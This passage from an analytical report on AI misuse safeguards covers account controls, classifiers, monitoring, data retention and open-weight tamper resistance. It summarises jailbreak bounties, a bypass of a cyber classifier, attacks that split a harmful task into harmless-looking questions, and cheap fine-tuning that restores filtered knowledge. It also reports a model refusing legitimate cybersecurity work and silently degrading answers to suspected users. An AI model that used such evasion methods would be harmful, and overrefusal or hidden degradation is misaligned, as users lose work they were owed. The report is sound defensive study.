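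That reasoning fails for harms that need only a few requests or a few hours. Clymer and colleagues leave such threats as an open problem, and the three-hour break-in described in the previous section would have ended long before a monthly review. The method works much better for slow projects, such as building a biological weapon, than for cybercrime.

Even for slow projects, the result depends heavily on figures that red teams cannot supply, such as how many people will attempt an attack and how long they will persist. Clymer and colleagues would survey experts to estimate these, and they describe their calculation as a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. If 20 per cent of the novices in the example would keep going for 150 days, rather than 5 per cent, the protected model would allow 0.2 successes a year instead of 0.05, with the same safeguards and red-team results. A developer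 can choose pessimistic values throughout, but Clymer and colleagues warn that this risks "crying wolf" and burdening companies unnecessarily.

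## How do access controls and monitoring make a hosted model costlier to misuse?

The provider of a hosted model can decide what to allow for each customer and each request. In a 2022 paper, Toby Shevlane named this approach "structured access", in which an interface limits what people can do with a model and keeps them from copying or modifying it. Access controls are rules about who may use a model or one of its capabilities, with checks to enforce them. Monitoring is the automatic or human review of requests, answers and accounts for signs of misuse.

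### From sign-up to ban

Suppose an extortionist wants a hosted model to help him break into a company's network. To open an account, he needs an email address, usually a phone number, and a way to pay. Getting these takes a few dollars and a few minutes, and leaves traces an investigator could follow. If the provider also checks identities, he has to buy or forge a document, or persuade someone to let him use their identity. That is more expensive, and it exposes him to the forger or accomplice before he has asked the model anything. Even then, his account gives him access only to a certain tier. To reach a version with fewer cyber safeguards, he would have to pass as a security professional, which requires a believable employer and some knowledge of the field.

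Once an attacker has access, a classifier scores each request and answer. If a request is blocked, he has to spend time trying again, and the block may count against his account. The provider also keeps a log, which doesn't hinder him at first. Automated systems, and sometimes analysts, review it later and can connect requests made on different days. If they recognise an attack, the provider closes the account, and he loses whatever he had paid for along with any work in progress. In serious cases the provider can pass the evidence to the police, which raises *q*, his chance of being caught.

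Identity checks and bans multiply each other's effect. If a new account costs an attacker *A* and he gets *b* requests out of it before the provider closes it, each request costs him an extra *A*/*b*. For a $20 account that lasts for 100 requests, that is 20 cents. An identity check that raises *A* to $200 increases the extra cost to $2, and reviewers who also cut *b* to 10 increase it to $20. A campaign of 5,000 requests would then cost $100,000 in accounts instead of $1,000. Each control is weaker alone, because an attacker who is never banned can spread the $200 over as many requests as he likes, and one who faces no identity check can replace a banned account for $20.

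The calculation applies poorly to an attacker who needs only ten answers, since one account is enough. It also leaves out anyone using a stolen API key, because the key belongs to a customer who has already passed every check. The provider depends mostly on the classifier to stop the first attacker, and on noticing a change in the customer's traffic to stop the second.

### Tiers of access

Carter and Butchello (2026) wrote *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats. The framework sets out which users should have to pass which checks. It sorts AI tools trained on biological data into four risk levels and sets separate conditions for people who receive the whole model and people who use it through an API. These tools are often more specialised than foundation models, but the same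 scheme could apply to a general model's biological capabilities.

| Risk level | Example | Who may have the full model | Who may use it through an API |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2, low | Covers many kinds of organism, but nobody has validated it in experiments | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3, medium | Redesigns one virus used in gene therapy | The same, with a reason to use the tool | Identifiable, legitimate users |
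| 4, high | Trained on genomes of dangerous pathogens and validated with new experiments | The same, with a specific project that needs it | The same, with a reason to use the tool |

Above the lowest level, using the API lowers the requirement by one step, because the host can monitor users and keep its safeguards in place. Google DeepMind already does something similar with AlphaFold 3, which predicts protein structures. Anyone can use a version of it through an interface, but only people with an academic or other non-commercial affiliation can download the weights.

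The suggested check for "identifiable, legitimate users" is an email address or phone number plus some link to a relevant institution. If users also need a reason for access, they would have to take a video call or show government identification, and prove that they belong to the scientific community, for example through publications. For a specific project, the host might ask for grant documents or contact a colleague who knows the plans.

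An impostor therefore faces a different kind of effort, as well as more of it. He may be able to get a university email address by himself, but he needs an accomplice to vouch for a project that does not exist. Some companies that make DNA to order also ask for signed approval from the institution's biosafety officer before making dangerous sequences. A real virologist with bad intentions would pass all of these checks. Carter and Butchello based their framework on case studies and expert interviews rather than trials with impostors, so it ranks the checks in a sensible order of difficulty but doesn't estimate how many attackers each would stop.

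### Restricted releases

In April 2026 Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, to selected organisations. In June it used one underlying model for two products, with different safeguards for different customers. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026) explains that Claude Fable 5 is the same model as Claude Mythos 5 with additional safeguards, particularly for cybersecurity and biology. Fable 5 was for general sale, while Mythos 5 went to trusted partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive security work.

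A model restricted to a few customers can still have many users. In *The waitlist is not the control*, Kale (2026) points out that such a model remains exposed through the contractors, support staff and partners of the organisations admitted to it. An attacker can look for the least careful person among them. Unauthorised parties do seem to have reached restricted models, according to reports mentioned in Homeland Security Newswire's *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War—to Itself*, though it is unclear how much they could do there. Restriction still makes access harder than on the open market, as the Russian-speaking criminal mentioned earlier found in more than a dozen failed attempts.

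Help Net Security's *Time to keep up with AI-driven attacks is narrowing, OpenAI says* (2026) describes OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme, which gives vetted defenders tiered access to more capable models, with stricter controls on the stronger capabilities. OpenAI initially argued for wider access, saying in April that confining such tools to a limited group of approved partners was the wrong approach, partly because attackers can do real harm with mid-tier models.

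By September the two companies' practices looked more alike. Both had a guarded model for everyone and a less guarded one for people they had checked. OpenAI said that the public version of GPT-6 Astra would refuse advanced cyber requests and that only a small group of testers would get its full cyber capabilities, although the company planned to widen access. Anthropic was selling Fable 5 to the public behind strict classifiers.

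### A classifier on every request

Anthropic's classifiers are the best documented. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) started with a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules about what the model may discuss. The rules on chemical weapons permit explanations of high-school chemistry but forbid help with acquiring restricted chemicals. A language model generated harmless and harmful conversations based on the rules, and the researchers trained two classifiers on them. One checks the user's request. The other checks the answer as the model produces it, and cuts it off if the text so far seems to be leading to something harmful. To cover a new danger, the developer can add a rule and generate new examples without waiting for real attacks.

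To test an early version of its classifier, Anthropic invited 405 people to look for a universal jailbreak and offered up to $15,000 for one. Participants had to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers estimate from usage logs that people spent 4,720 hours trying (90 per cent interval 3,242 to 7,417). Nobody got all ten answers with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give, although some participants extracted harmful information. One report seemed to succeed only because a software error had let some text through after the classifier flagged it.

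By the rule of three from the previous section, no success in 4,720 hours would imply, with 95 per cent confidence, an average time to success of at least 1,570 hours. That estimate assumes a constant rate of discovery, and it overstates the classifiers' strength because hundreds of people working separately must often have repeated one another's failures. The early version also refused too many harmless requests to be a practical product.

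A later version, which covered chemical weapons, was much less obstructive. It refused an additional 0.38 per cent of real traffic and added 23.7 per cent to the computing needed to run the model. In automated tests it refused over 95 per cent of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14 per cent for the model without classifiers. The 4,720 hours and the 0.38 per cent describe different systems, so it would be wrong to quote them together as the strength and drawback of one safeguard.

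A second round of human testing suggests that classifiers are much easier to jailbreak when they refuse fewer requests. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested the 2025 classifier design, set to refuse only about one in a thousand requests from a public collection of conversations. Red-teamers found four jailbreaks that got the model to answer all eight target questions with half the detail of an unprotected model, after an average of 27 hours by their own count. The questions and the testers' methods had also changed, so the lower refusal rate may not explain the whole drop from thousands of hours to 27.

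The researchers then built an "exchange classifier", which reads each answer together with the request that led to it. Testers found 2 serious weaknesses in 226,000 queries, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the older design, and the only universal jailbreak they found took 100 hours. These counts are small. At the older design's rate, 226,000 queries would yield about four weaknesses on average, and chance alone would produce two or fewer about one time in five. The exchange classifier also cost about 50 per cent more to run.

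Most of the remaining work went into reducing the computing required. In the final system, a simple probe screens every exchange by reading internal activity that the guarded model already produces, which takes almost no extra computing. Only suspicious exchanges go on to a more computationally demanding check. The system needs less than a fortieth of the computing that the exchange classifier uses, and about one twenty-seventh of what the older design uses. If the 2025 overhead is still a fair guide, that would be around 1 per cent of the model's own computing.

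The final system flagged 0.05 per cent of real traffic, which for a provider with a million requests a day means about 500 refusals instead of 3,800. In over 1,700 hours of red-teaming, nobody got answers to all eight questions comparable in detail to an unprotected model's. But Cunningham and colleagues admit in a footnote that expert red-teamers outside the bounty broke an intermediate version that had also withstood the bounty by that standard, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools. A bounty that nobody wins is therefore better evidence that a system can resist ordinary attackers than that it can resist the best ones.

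### Harmless questions that add up

In January 2025 a man blew up a vehicle outside a Las Vegas hotel. He had used ChatGPT while preparing, and had asked it, among other things, whether fireworks were legal in Arizona. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi et al., 2025) uses the case to show how misuse can be spread over requests that look harmless individually. A classifier may therefore judge each request correctly and block none of them.

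Brown and colleagues imagine an attacker with two models. The strong one has safeguards, and the weak one will answer anything but does not know enough. The attacker puts only harmless-looking questions to the strong model and leaves the rest of the work to the weak one. For a set of harmful tasks *T*, the uplift is

Δ(*T*) = *r*<sub>attack</sub>(*T*) − *r*<sub>weak</sub>(*T*),

where *r*<sub>attack</sub> is the share of tasks the attacker completes with the strong model's help and *r*<sub>weak</sub> is the share the weak model completes alone. Subtracting the second term matters because many older safety tests contain tasks that a weak model can already do.

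The researchers therefore needed questions that weak models got wrong, well-guarded models refused, and strong models without such guards could answer. From 4,800 candidates, they kept 50 biology questions and some on cybersecurity. When asked the biology questions directly, GPT-5 answered only 1.3 per cent correctly because it refused nearly all of them. The best conventional jailbreak raised this to 18.7 per cent, and spreading the task over harmless-looking questions raised it to 50.6 per cent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 3.0 per cent correctly when asked directly, 46.7 per cent with the best jailbreak, and 46.0 per cent when the task was spread out. Spreading the task thus had its clearest advantage over jailbreaks on the model that resisted them best.

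These percentages are not the uplift, because the questions were multiple-choice and the weak model scored close to random guessing. If guessing earns 25 per cent, as it does with four options, the uplift from GPT-5 was about 26 percentage points. That figure is approximate because there were only 50 questions and agreement among models was used in place of verified answers.

The paper measures detection by AUC, the probability that a detector ranks a randomly chosen harmful item above a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. A standard classifier scored 0.71 on jailbreaks but only 0.60 on the harmless-looking questions. Training it on examples of each attack raised the scores to 0.89 and 0.76.

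The researchers then used the detector to assess users instead of single requests, by considering the most suspicious requests from each user's history together. This raised the small classifier's score only from 0.76 to 0.79. The score of a larger model, which was better at reasoning about a long list, rose from 0.71 to 0.86. Despite this progress, an attacker who adapts to the defence can still drive up the number of false alarms.

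False alarms are a serious problem because attackers are rare. Suppose 100 of a provider's million users are attackers, and a detector catches 80 of them but also flags 1 per cent of everyone else. The detector flags about 10,000 innocent people, or 125 for each attacker it catches. Closing every flagged account would be indefensible, but a provider can use the flags to decide whom to check further. Carter and Butchello suggest extra verification for people who make unusually many requests, and say that even simple counts and patterns of queries can reveal unusual use.

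A user's history is also useful only if the provider knows which requests come from the same user, which Brown and colleagues assume. In practice, an attacker with ten accounts can split requests among them, leaving ten short histories. Expensive accounts therefore make misuse easier to detect and each ban a greater loss to the attacker.

### Keeping records without handing them over

A provider has to store requests to compare them. Anthropic gives the example of an attacker who sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one will work, a pattern that is visible only when the prompts are viewed together. Many businesses had bought access to models under "zero data retention" terms, under which the provider analyses prompts and answers and then discards them. From 9 June 2026, Anthropic required 30 days' retention for its Mythos-class models, including Fable 5. By default, no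 employee can read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers may read them in certain circumstances, such as when an automated system flags a conversation, and a tamper-proof log records each time they do.

In *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*, Metz reports that Anthropic acknowledged the rule would be unpopular and could hurt its business. Banks and other regulated firms were especially unhappy because they have to control who sees privileged legal documents or confidential financial information. They objected mainly to an outside reviewer rather than to review itself, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026).

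Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards entered public beta on 23 November 2026. The customer stores prompts and answers for 30 days in its own cloud account, encrypted with its own keys. The cloud service runs Anthropic's software, which makes occasional 15-minute scans of the stored data for signs of an attack. If the software finds a pattern, it creates a "Safety Case" for the customer's security team. Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) reports that these cases contain no prompts or responses. Metz adds that Anthropic also receives an alert but cannot open the related data.

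The system seems best suited to catching the use of stolen credentials. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* says that some misuse came through credentials taken from business customers, and that such thefts are hard to detect without watching for abnormal behaviour. The customer is a victim in these cases, so it has good reason to investigate. If the credentials came from a bank, for example, the thief now has to escape the notice of the bank's own security staff, who know what its employees normally do.

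If the customer is the one misusing the model, the alert goes to the culprit. The dating-app studio described earlier would have been very unlikely to report itself. Anthropic would know that something had triggered an alarm, but would have to decide what to do about the account without seeing the evidence. Restricting the system to eligible organisations reduces this risk, because a large bank is easier to identify and has more to lose than an anonymous start-up.

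The system has other gaps. According to Exame's *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026), coverage on Anthropic's own platform does not automatically extend to uploaded files, the results of batch jobs or sessions of its managed agents. When Anthropic announced the system in September, it did not say what time span of traffic each scan covers, which affects how well the scans would catch misuse spread out over time. Customers also have to pay people to read the alerts. Detection rates do not seem to be public, so outsiders can only infer the design's effect on attackers.

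OpenAI is pursuing the same goal with Private Safety Processing, which looks for misuse across related interactions and sends the company only a narrowly defined signal, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). Metz reports that OpenAI is also testing a way to hide prompts and answers from itself even while its models process them.

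Individuals and small firms have gained less from this competition, and privacy from the provider is becoming something only large organisations can negotiate. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback* reports that the June retention rule still covers non-enterprise subscribers who use the strongest models.

### Costs for legitimate users

Fable 5 went on sale on 9 June 2026, and customers soon complained that it refused anything related to cybersecurity and sent them to a weaker model. The model had also been silently limiting its answers to users whom Anthropic suspected of trying to copy its technology. Anthropic apologised on 11 June. A hidden limit has some value because a copier may waste days on deliberately poor answers. But an honest researcher suspected by mistake loses just as much time, and has no reason to appeal because nothing appears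 to be wrong.

The next day the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's statement, quoted in Willison (2026), says the order covered people inside and outside the country, including the company's own employees, and gave no details of the security concern. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) points out that the order did not require a general shutdown. But Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everybody. Mythos 5 came back on 26 June, but only for selected American organisations. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the following day.

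A provider can base access rules only on what it knows about its users. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advises developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls to verify users' nationality. Such checks would have kept Fable 5 available to Americans, but they would have required collecting more personal information from everyone. They would also have been a poor defence against misuse, because they would have admitted an American extortionist and excluded Anthropic's foreign engineers.

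The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way past one of Fable 5's cyber safeguards. InfoCom's *Οι ΗΠΑ άρουν τους περιορισμούς στα μοντέλα Fable 5 και Mythos 5* (2026) and Financial Express' *Fable 5 is back* both report Anthropic's reply that less capable models could find the same software flaws. If so, the bypass gave an attacker no more help than models already on sale. Anthropic ran this test itself, although researchers from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also evaluated the old and new safeguards.

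Anthropic retrained the classifier, which it says now blocks the technique more than 99 per cent of the time. The company accepted that the classifier would also wrongly block more ordinary coding and debugging, and defends these errors as a deliberate safety margin. If the classifier also blocks harmless requests that are close to dangerous ones, an attacker who gets slightly past the boundary still gets nothing dangerous. When Fable 5 blocks a request, it now notifies the user and passes the request to an older model, Opus 4.8, so someone repairing software gets a weaker answer instead of none.

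A model that gives weaker answers may also slow down security staff who are fixing flaws. In Help Net Security's *Who pays when you gate cyber-capable AI models?* (2026), Jaya Baloo of the security company Aisle concedes that restrictions can raise attackers' costs and reduce how many of them can quickly weaponise a new technique. But she argues that defenders need the same capabilities and are usually short of time, staff and money. She compares the restrictions to the 1990s export controls on encryption, which she thinks mainly delayed defenders. Baloo's company has an interest in the question, but it is hard to dispute that defenders need the same capabilities as attackers.

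In *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, Saxe (2026) favors making the strongest hosted models widely available and relying on monitoring, abuse detection and rapid response. He thinks attackers are unlikely to depend on models whose dedicated teams will watch and block them. This supports monitoring as a deterrent, even if some attackers switch to another model. The argument is less persuasive for break-ins that take only hours.

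Most developers and policy groups have sought to favour defenders instead of treating everyone alike. IAPS's *Policy Actions for Enabling Cyber Defense Through Differential Access* calls this "differential access", in which developers shape access to powerful cyber capabilities to give defenders the advantage. Aspen Digital proposes "Responsible Advanced Access", modelled on how researchers report a software flaw privately and give the affected company time to fix it. Either scheme would hinder attackers more than defenders, provided that defenders can easily prove who they are.

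Small defenders often cannot get access to restricted models. Broadband Breakfast's *Gatekeeping by AI Frontier Labs Could Leave Critical Infrastructure Exposed* (2026) describes a panel where speakers raised this concern about rural telecom companies and other small operators of critical infrastructure. Vaibhav Garg of Comcast argued that private companies should not decide alone who gets access, and asked for a public and transparent process. He added that access alone would not protect many organisations, because they lack the staff to check and repair the flaws a model finds. OpenAI's plan to reach smaller infrastructure providers through intermediaries would help with access and perhaps with the lack of staff.

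Biologists face similar exclusion. Carter and Butchello warn that tests of legitimacy tend to favour people at established, wealthy institutions over those at newer or poorer ones, particularly in the Global South. One of their interviewees wanted a human to judge applications instead of relying on automated checks. Human review would be fairer to scientists without a well-known employer, but an impostor could try to persuade the reviewer, and small developers may not be able to afford it.

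The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, criticizes the developers' own conduct. In *EFF's AI Cybersecurity Policy Framework*, McKinney and Python (2026) write that some of the largest technology companies neglected basic precautions when they tested AI systems connected to the internet. The resulting breaches affected Hugging Face and the Australian healthcare system's website, among others, and the developers detected most of them only long afterwards because they monitored the tests inadequately. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI accepts that its incidents show a need for stronger standards across the industry, and it wants governments to require developers, hosting services and users to secure the systems they control. Monitoring internal tests differs from monitoring customers, but a company that took weeks to notice break-ins by its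 own agents has not shown that it would notice break-ins by a customer sooner.

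## Can misuse stay expensive once a model's weights are public?

The extortionist in the previous section had to open an account, get his requests past a classifier and avoid a ban. If he downloads an open-weight model instead, he needs no account and nobody sees what he asks. The developer can publish a classifier along with the weights, but whoever runs the model can leave it out. *Deep Ignorance*, a blog post from the open-model non-profit EleutherAI, says that refusal training and input filters are plausibly effective only when people use a model through an interface its developer monitors.

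In the decision rule used earlier, downloading the weights removes the cost of replacing closed accounts and most of the risk of being caught through the provider. The attacker still has to pay for computing and may have to retrain the model before it will help him. The developer can make that retraining harder only through how it trains the model before release. Tamper resistance is how much retraining or alteration a safeguard can withstand in an open-weight model.

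### Structural and technical measures

*Self-Destructing Models* (Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) divides the ways of preventing misuse into two groups. Structural measures, such as export controls, access restrictions and licences, keep a model away from malicious people or give its developer a legal remedy against them. Technical measures change the model, or the software around it, to make the model harder to misuse, even for someone who already has it.

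The paper finds weaknesses in export controls, licences and technical measures. Export controls on chips make it harder to train a large model from scratch, but by 2023 one project was already running models with billions of parameters on a laptop. Licences restrain only people who respect them or whom a court can reach. Meta gave its Llama model to approved applicants, but the weights soon leaked onto a file-sharing network. Technical measures were also weak. Users of the image generator Stable Diffusion were sharing instructions for removing its safety filter in five seconds, and fine-tuning removed refusal training.

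Henderson and colleagues therefore assume that the weights of capable models will eventually become public, through release or a leak, and look for a protection that stays in the weights. Their aim is that an attacker "would rather start from scratch" than adapt the published model to a harmful task, while everyone else can still use it for its intended tasks. They call this task blocking, and they call the resulting models self-destructing. The second name is slightly misleading, because nothing gets erased and the attacker just gets no head start from the model.

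### Two ways to measure a head start

A pretrained model can learn a new task from a few examples, whereas an untrained network of the same design, whose weights are random numbers, usually needs many more. Suppose an attacker has a set *D*<sub>n</sub> of *n* examples of a harmful task. He tries various retraining procedures *f* and keeps the one that gives the best score *M*. If *θ* stands for the pretrained weights and *θ*<sub>r</sub> for random ones, his gain from the pretrained model is

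*E*<sub>data</sub>(*n*) = max<sub>f</sub> *M*(*f*(*θ*, *D*<sub>n</sub>)) − max<sub>f</sub> *M*(*f*(*θ*<sub>r</sub>, *D*<sub>n</sub>)).

An attacker's gain from a pretrained model is the best score he can reach with it minus the best he can reach with an untrained model and the same data. If 100 examples bring the pretrained model to 85 per cent accuracy and the untrained one to 60, the gain is 25 points. Henderson and colleagues average the gain over different amounts of data and count blocking as ideal when the average is zero or less. A negative average gives no more protection than zero, since the attacker can discard the weights and start with random ones. An attacker with a larger budget can try more training procedures and may find a better one.

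If examples are plentiful, even an untrained network may learn the task eventually, and the pretrained model's advantage is that it learns faster. The paper measures this advantage as the computing power saved in reaching a given score *s*:

*E*<sub>compute</sub>(*s*) = *C*(*θ*<sub>r</sub>, *s*) − *C*(*θ*, *s*),

where *C* is the computing power needed to reach *s* from each starting point. If that takes 1,000 hours on one processor from scratch and 10 from the pretrained weights, the attacker saves 990 hours. A developer wants this saving to be zero for harmful tasks and large for all others. Henderson and colleagues tested only the gain from limited data and left computing power to later work.

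### Training against a simulated attacker

To use meta-learned adversarial censoring, the developer has to decide in advance which task to block and collect examples of both that task and a task to keep. The model consists of a main network and a small output layer for each task.

In each round of training, an inner loop copies the network and retrains the copy on the harmful task for several steps, as an attacker would, recording the copy's error on fresh examples after each step. An outer loop then adjusts the original weights so that copies retrained from them will make larger errors. The outer loop also improves the simulated attacker's output layer and learning rate (how far each step changes the weights), so that the defence has to work against a strong attack.

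The outer loop adjusts the original weights to make the following quantity as small as possible:

*ℓ*<sub>wanted</sub> − (1/*K*) Σ *ℓ*<sub>harmful</sub>(*k*).

Here *ℓ* measures error, and the sum runs over the *K* steps of simulated retraining. The quantity is small when the model does well on the wanted task and still does badly on the harmful one after retraining. Without the first term, the program could make the quantity small by ruining the whole network.

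Maximising error can backfire when a task has only two possible answers, because an attacker can reverse the answers of a model that is always wrong and get the right ones. The researchers therefore let the simulated attacker rescale or reverse the copy's outputs before measuring the error.

### One blocked task

Henderson and colleagues used BERT-tiny, a language model with only a few million parameters, and a set of professional biographies. They wanted the model to identify each person's profession but not their gender. An oppressive government might use a similar tool to pick out members of a minority. With the original pronouns, even an untrained model could identify gender with over 90 per cent accuracy after ten examples, so pretraining would have given an attacker hardly any advantage for the researchers to remove. They made the task harder by replacing the pronouns with "they" and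 "their".

Each simulated attacker had 50 trials to find the best retraining settings, and the researchers repeated the search six times with different samples of data. The attackers could also choose settings using the full evaluation set, which someone short of data would not have. Even so, the blocked model did almost exactly as badly at identifying gender as an untrained one, whatever the amount of data. Sixteen steps of simulated retraining were enough to produce this effect, although the attackers could retrain for up to 1,000 steps. An older method that removes information without simulating retraining made no visible difference.

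The blocked model also learned to identify professions from fewer examples than the ordinary BERT-tiny. The researchers point out that this comparison favors the blocked model because it had already trained on professions.

A test this small can show that weights with the desired property exist, since a persistent attacker gained almost nothing from them on one task and they remained useful for another. It also shows that simulating the attacker's retraining mattered, since the older method failed. But it provides little evidence about a model with billions of parameters and thousands of uses, where blocking weapons research might also damage vaccine research. The attackers used the same general kind of retraining as the simulation, and the researchers left other kinds for later. The experiment also didn't make misuse financially expensive, since training a network as small as BERT-tiny from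 scratch costs next to nothing. Henderson and colleagues describe their work as only a first step.

### Safeguards added after training

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa et al., 2024) applied a similar idea to much larger language models. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025), the paper behind EleutherAI's post, cites two later evaluations, one co-authored by Peter Henderson, in which the 2024 method struggled to resist retraining and made models less fluent and worse at unrelated tasks. O'Brien and colleagues did not test the method themselves because they considered it too expensive and delicate. They report that attackers could consistently undo the tamper-resistance techniques of the time within several hundred steps of retraining, and often in far fewer.

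One likely reason is that a developer can simulate only some of the ways an attacker might retrain the model. O'Brien and colleagues suggest a deeper reason, that training applied to a finished model mostly suppresses its knowledge instead of removing it. This would also explain why refusals were so cheap to remove from Llama-2-Chat.

### Leaving the knowledge out

If dangerous knowledge is hard to remove from a finished model, a developer can try not to teach it. O'Brien and colleagues trained several language models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and others on data without documents about dual-use biology. Their filter first looked for terms from a list. The version that needed the least computing discarded every document with two or more of these terms, which removed about 8 per cent of the main training data, including much harmless science. In a more careful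 version for the last stage of training, a small classifier checked the flagged documents and restored many of them. Filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing needed to train the model.

The researchers then tested the models on multiple-choice biology questions that serve as a harmless stand-in for weapons knowledge. The original test was easy to exploit, since always choosing the longest answer scored 46 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. They therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and also ran a version in which the model never saw the options together. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, and their scores on unrelated subjects did not fall.

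To simulate an attacker, the researchers retrained the models on scientific papers about the missing subjects. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this retraining, on about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words), over ten times as much as the safeguards added after training. Retraining on Wikipedia articles did not increase the filtered models' knowledge of the missing subjects, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a technique that scrambles a finished model's internal processing of harmful material. A company could therefore remove that safeguard by accident while adapting a model to its own documents.

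The filtered models could still use information supplied to them. Given a summary of a paper containing the answer, models did well with or without filtering. O'Brien and colleagues note that this may be little help to a person who can find the right passage, since that person can also read it. This is less reassuring for stronger models, which might combine many technical papers into a plan that a novice could not work out. Circuit breaking made the filtered models worse at using such passages, but no combination of defences withstood both retraining and supplied information.

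Filtering also seems to work much better against some threats than others. Other researchers had found that removing toxic text from the training data sometimes made models easier to manipulate. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts that appear in only a few documents, but not for general tendencies such as being abusive or going along with harmful requests. If so, filtering may hinder a novice poisoner but would do little to stop the dating-app studio, whose model needed no rare knowledge.

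The researchers also tried teaching the models false biology, hoping this would make the truth harder to learn. This did not convincingly improve on filtering alone, and it often raised the models' scores on the test. The researchers suspect the false documents made the models familiar enough with the vocabulary to guess better.

These models were much weaker than commercial ones, and nobody had trained them to follow instructions. The evidence from a released product is less clear. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) examines gpt-oss, an open-weight model that OpenAI trained on a reduced share of biology data. The researchers expected OpenAI's o4-mini, a hosted model of similar general ability trained without this reduction, to be better at biology, but it was not. They conclude that filtering "did not lead to easy wins", but suggest that attackers might not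 gain much either by training gpt-oss further on biology. Both could be true, because if the filter removed little knowledge, further training would have little to restore.

### Models trained on genes and proteins

Some specialised models learn from biological sequences instead of text, and their developers usually release the weights. The developers of Evo 2, which models DNA, left the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells out of its training data. In *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) tested how robust this safeguard is, using a set of evaluations called BioRiskEval.

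Researchers retrained a 7-billion-parameter version of Evo 2 on viruses from a single genus, holding back one species. Within 50 training steps, the model could predict that species' sequences about as well as harmless DNA of a kind in its original training data. This took 0.72 hours on one H100, a processor widely used for AI. When they held back a whole genus, the model had to learn from more distant relatives and did much worse. In one family of viruses, 1,000 steps reduced its uncertainty about the missing genus by about 20 per cent, but it still predicted those sequences less well than harmless DNA. In another family, 2,000 steps made no significant difference.

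The ability to predict how mutations affect a virus took longer to restore. After 2,000 steps and 28.9 hours of computing, the correlation between the model's predictions and laboratory measurements rose from 0.034 to 0.164, where 1 is perfect agreement. Some of this ability may never have been missing, because the researchers found signals in the original model's internal activity that predicted mutation effects about as well as a protein model whose training data included such viruses.

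However, that is a weak standard. Wei, Siegel and Henderson report a correlation of only around 0.2 in *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* and call it far too low for reliable malicious use. The experiments therefore show that the filter was easy to undo, but they don't show that undoing it produced a dangerous model.

On 26 October 2026, UK AISI, the British institute that timed the jailbreaks described earlier, published an assessment of training-data filtering in open-weight protein models. It found filtering effective and selective but "not necessarily durable against fine-tuning". The details seem to be in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026). Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, several of whom work at the institute, trained protein models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without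 viral proteins in the data. By comparing the filtered and unfiltered models, they could measure what each filter removed and when retraining had restored it.

Filtering worked better in larger models. From the smallest size to the largest, the unfiltered models became much better at predicting the effects of mutations in both viral and other proteins. Filtering out viral proteins removed less than 1 per cent of the training data, but the filtered models achieved only 36 per cent of that improvement on viral proteins, compared with 99 per cent on the others. The estimate for viral proteins is rough, with a 95 per cent interval from 13 to 60 per cent, and most of the loss came from one family of viruses, but the filter still clearly reduced the capability it targeted.

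Retraining on the missing proteins then restored nearly all of the lost performance. In the most expensive case, retraining the largest model took 12 to 20 hours on one H100, or $47 to $79 at $4 an hour. Retraining slightly reduced performance on other proteins, but that would matter little to someone interested in viruses.

Restoring the largest model took roughly three to six times as much computing as restoring the next largest, which has 650 million parameters. Maiwald and colleagues think the cost could plausibly become a substantial obstacle for much larger models. If it kept growing in proportion to size, restoring a model a hundred times larger than their largest would cost about $5,000 to $8,000. Even the hypothetical novice in Clymer and colleagues' safety case, who has less than $30,000, might afford that. However, this extrapolation goes far beyond the tested sizes, and Maiwald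 and colleagues trained only one model for each combination of size and filter.

### Why do the verdicts differ?

In August 2025 UK AISI described filtering as potentially over ten times better at resisting malicious retraining than defences added after training. Fourteen months later it doubted that the same approach was durable. O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with other safeguards, while Maiwald and colleagues compared it with an attacker's budget, so their results conflict less than UK AISI's two statements suggest. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that undoing the filter in *Deep Ignorance* would also cost less than $100. Other safeguards were so cheap to undo that one ten times stronger could still cost an attacker less than that.

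The table compares the three studies, using $4 an hour for the genome model and the researchers' own prices for the others.

| Study | Model | What retraining restored | Retraining | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
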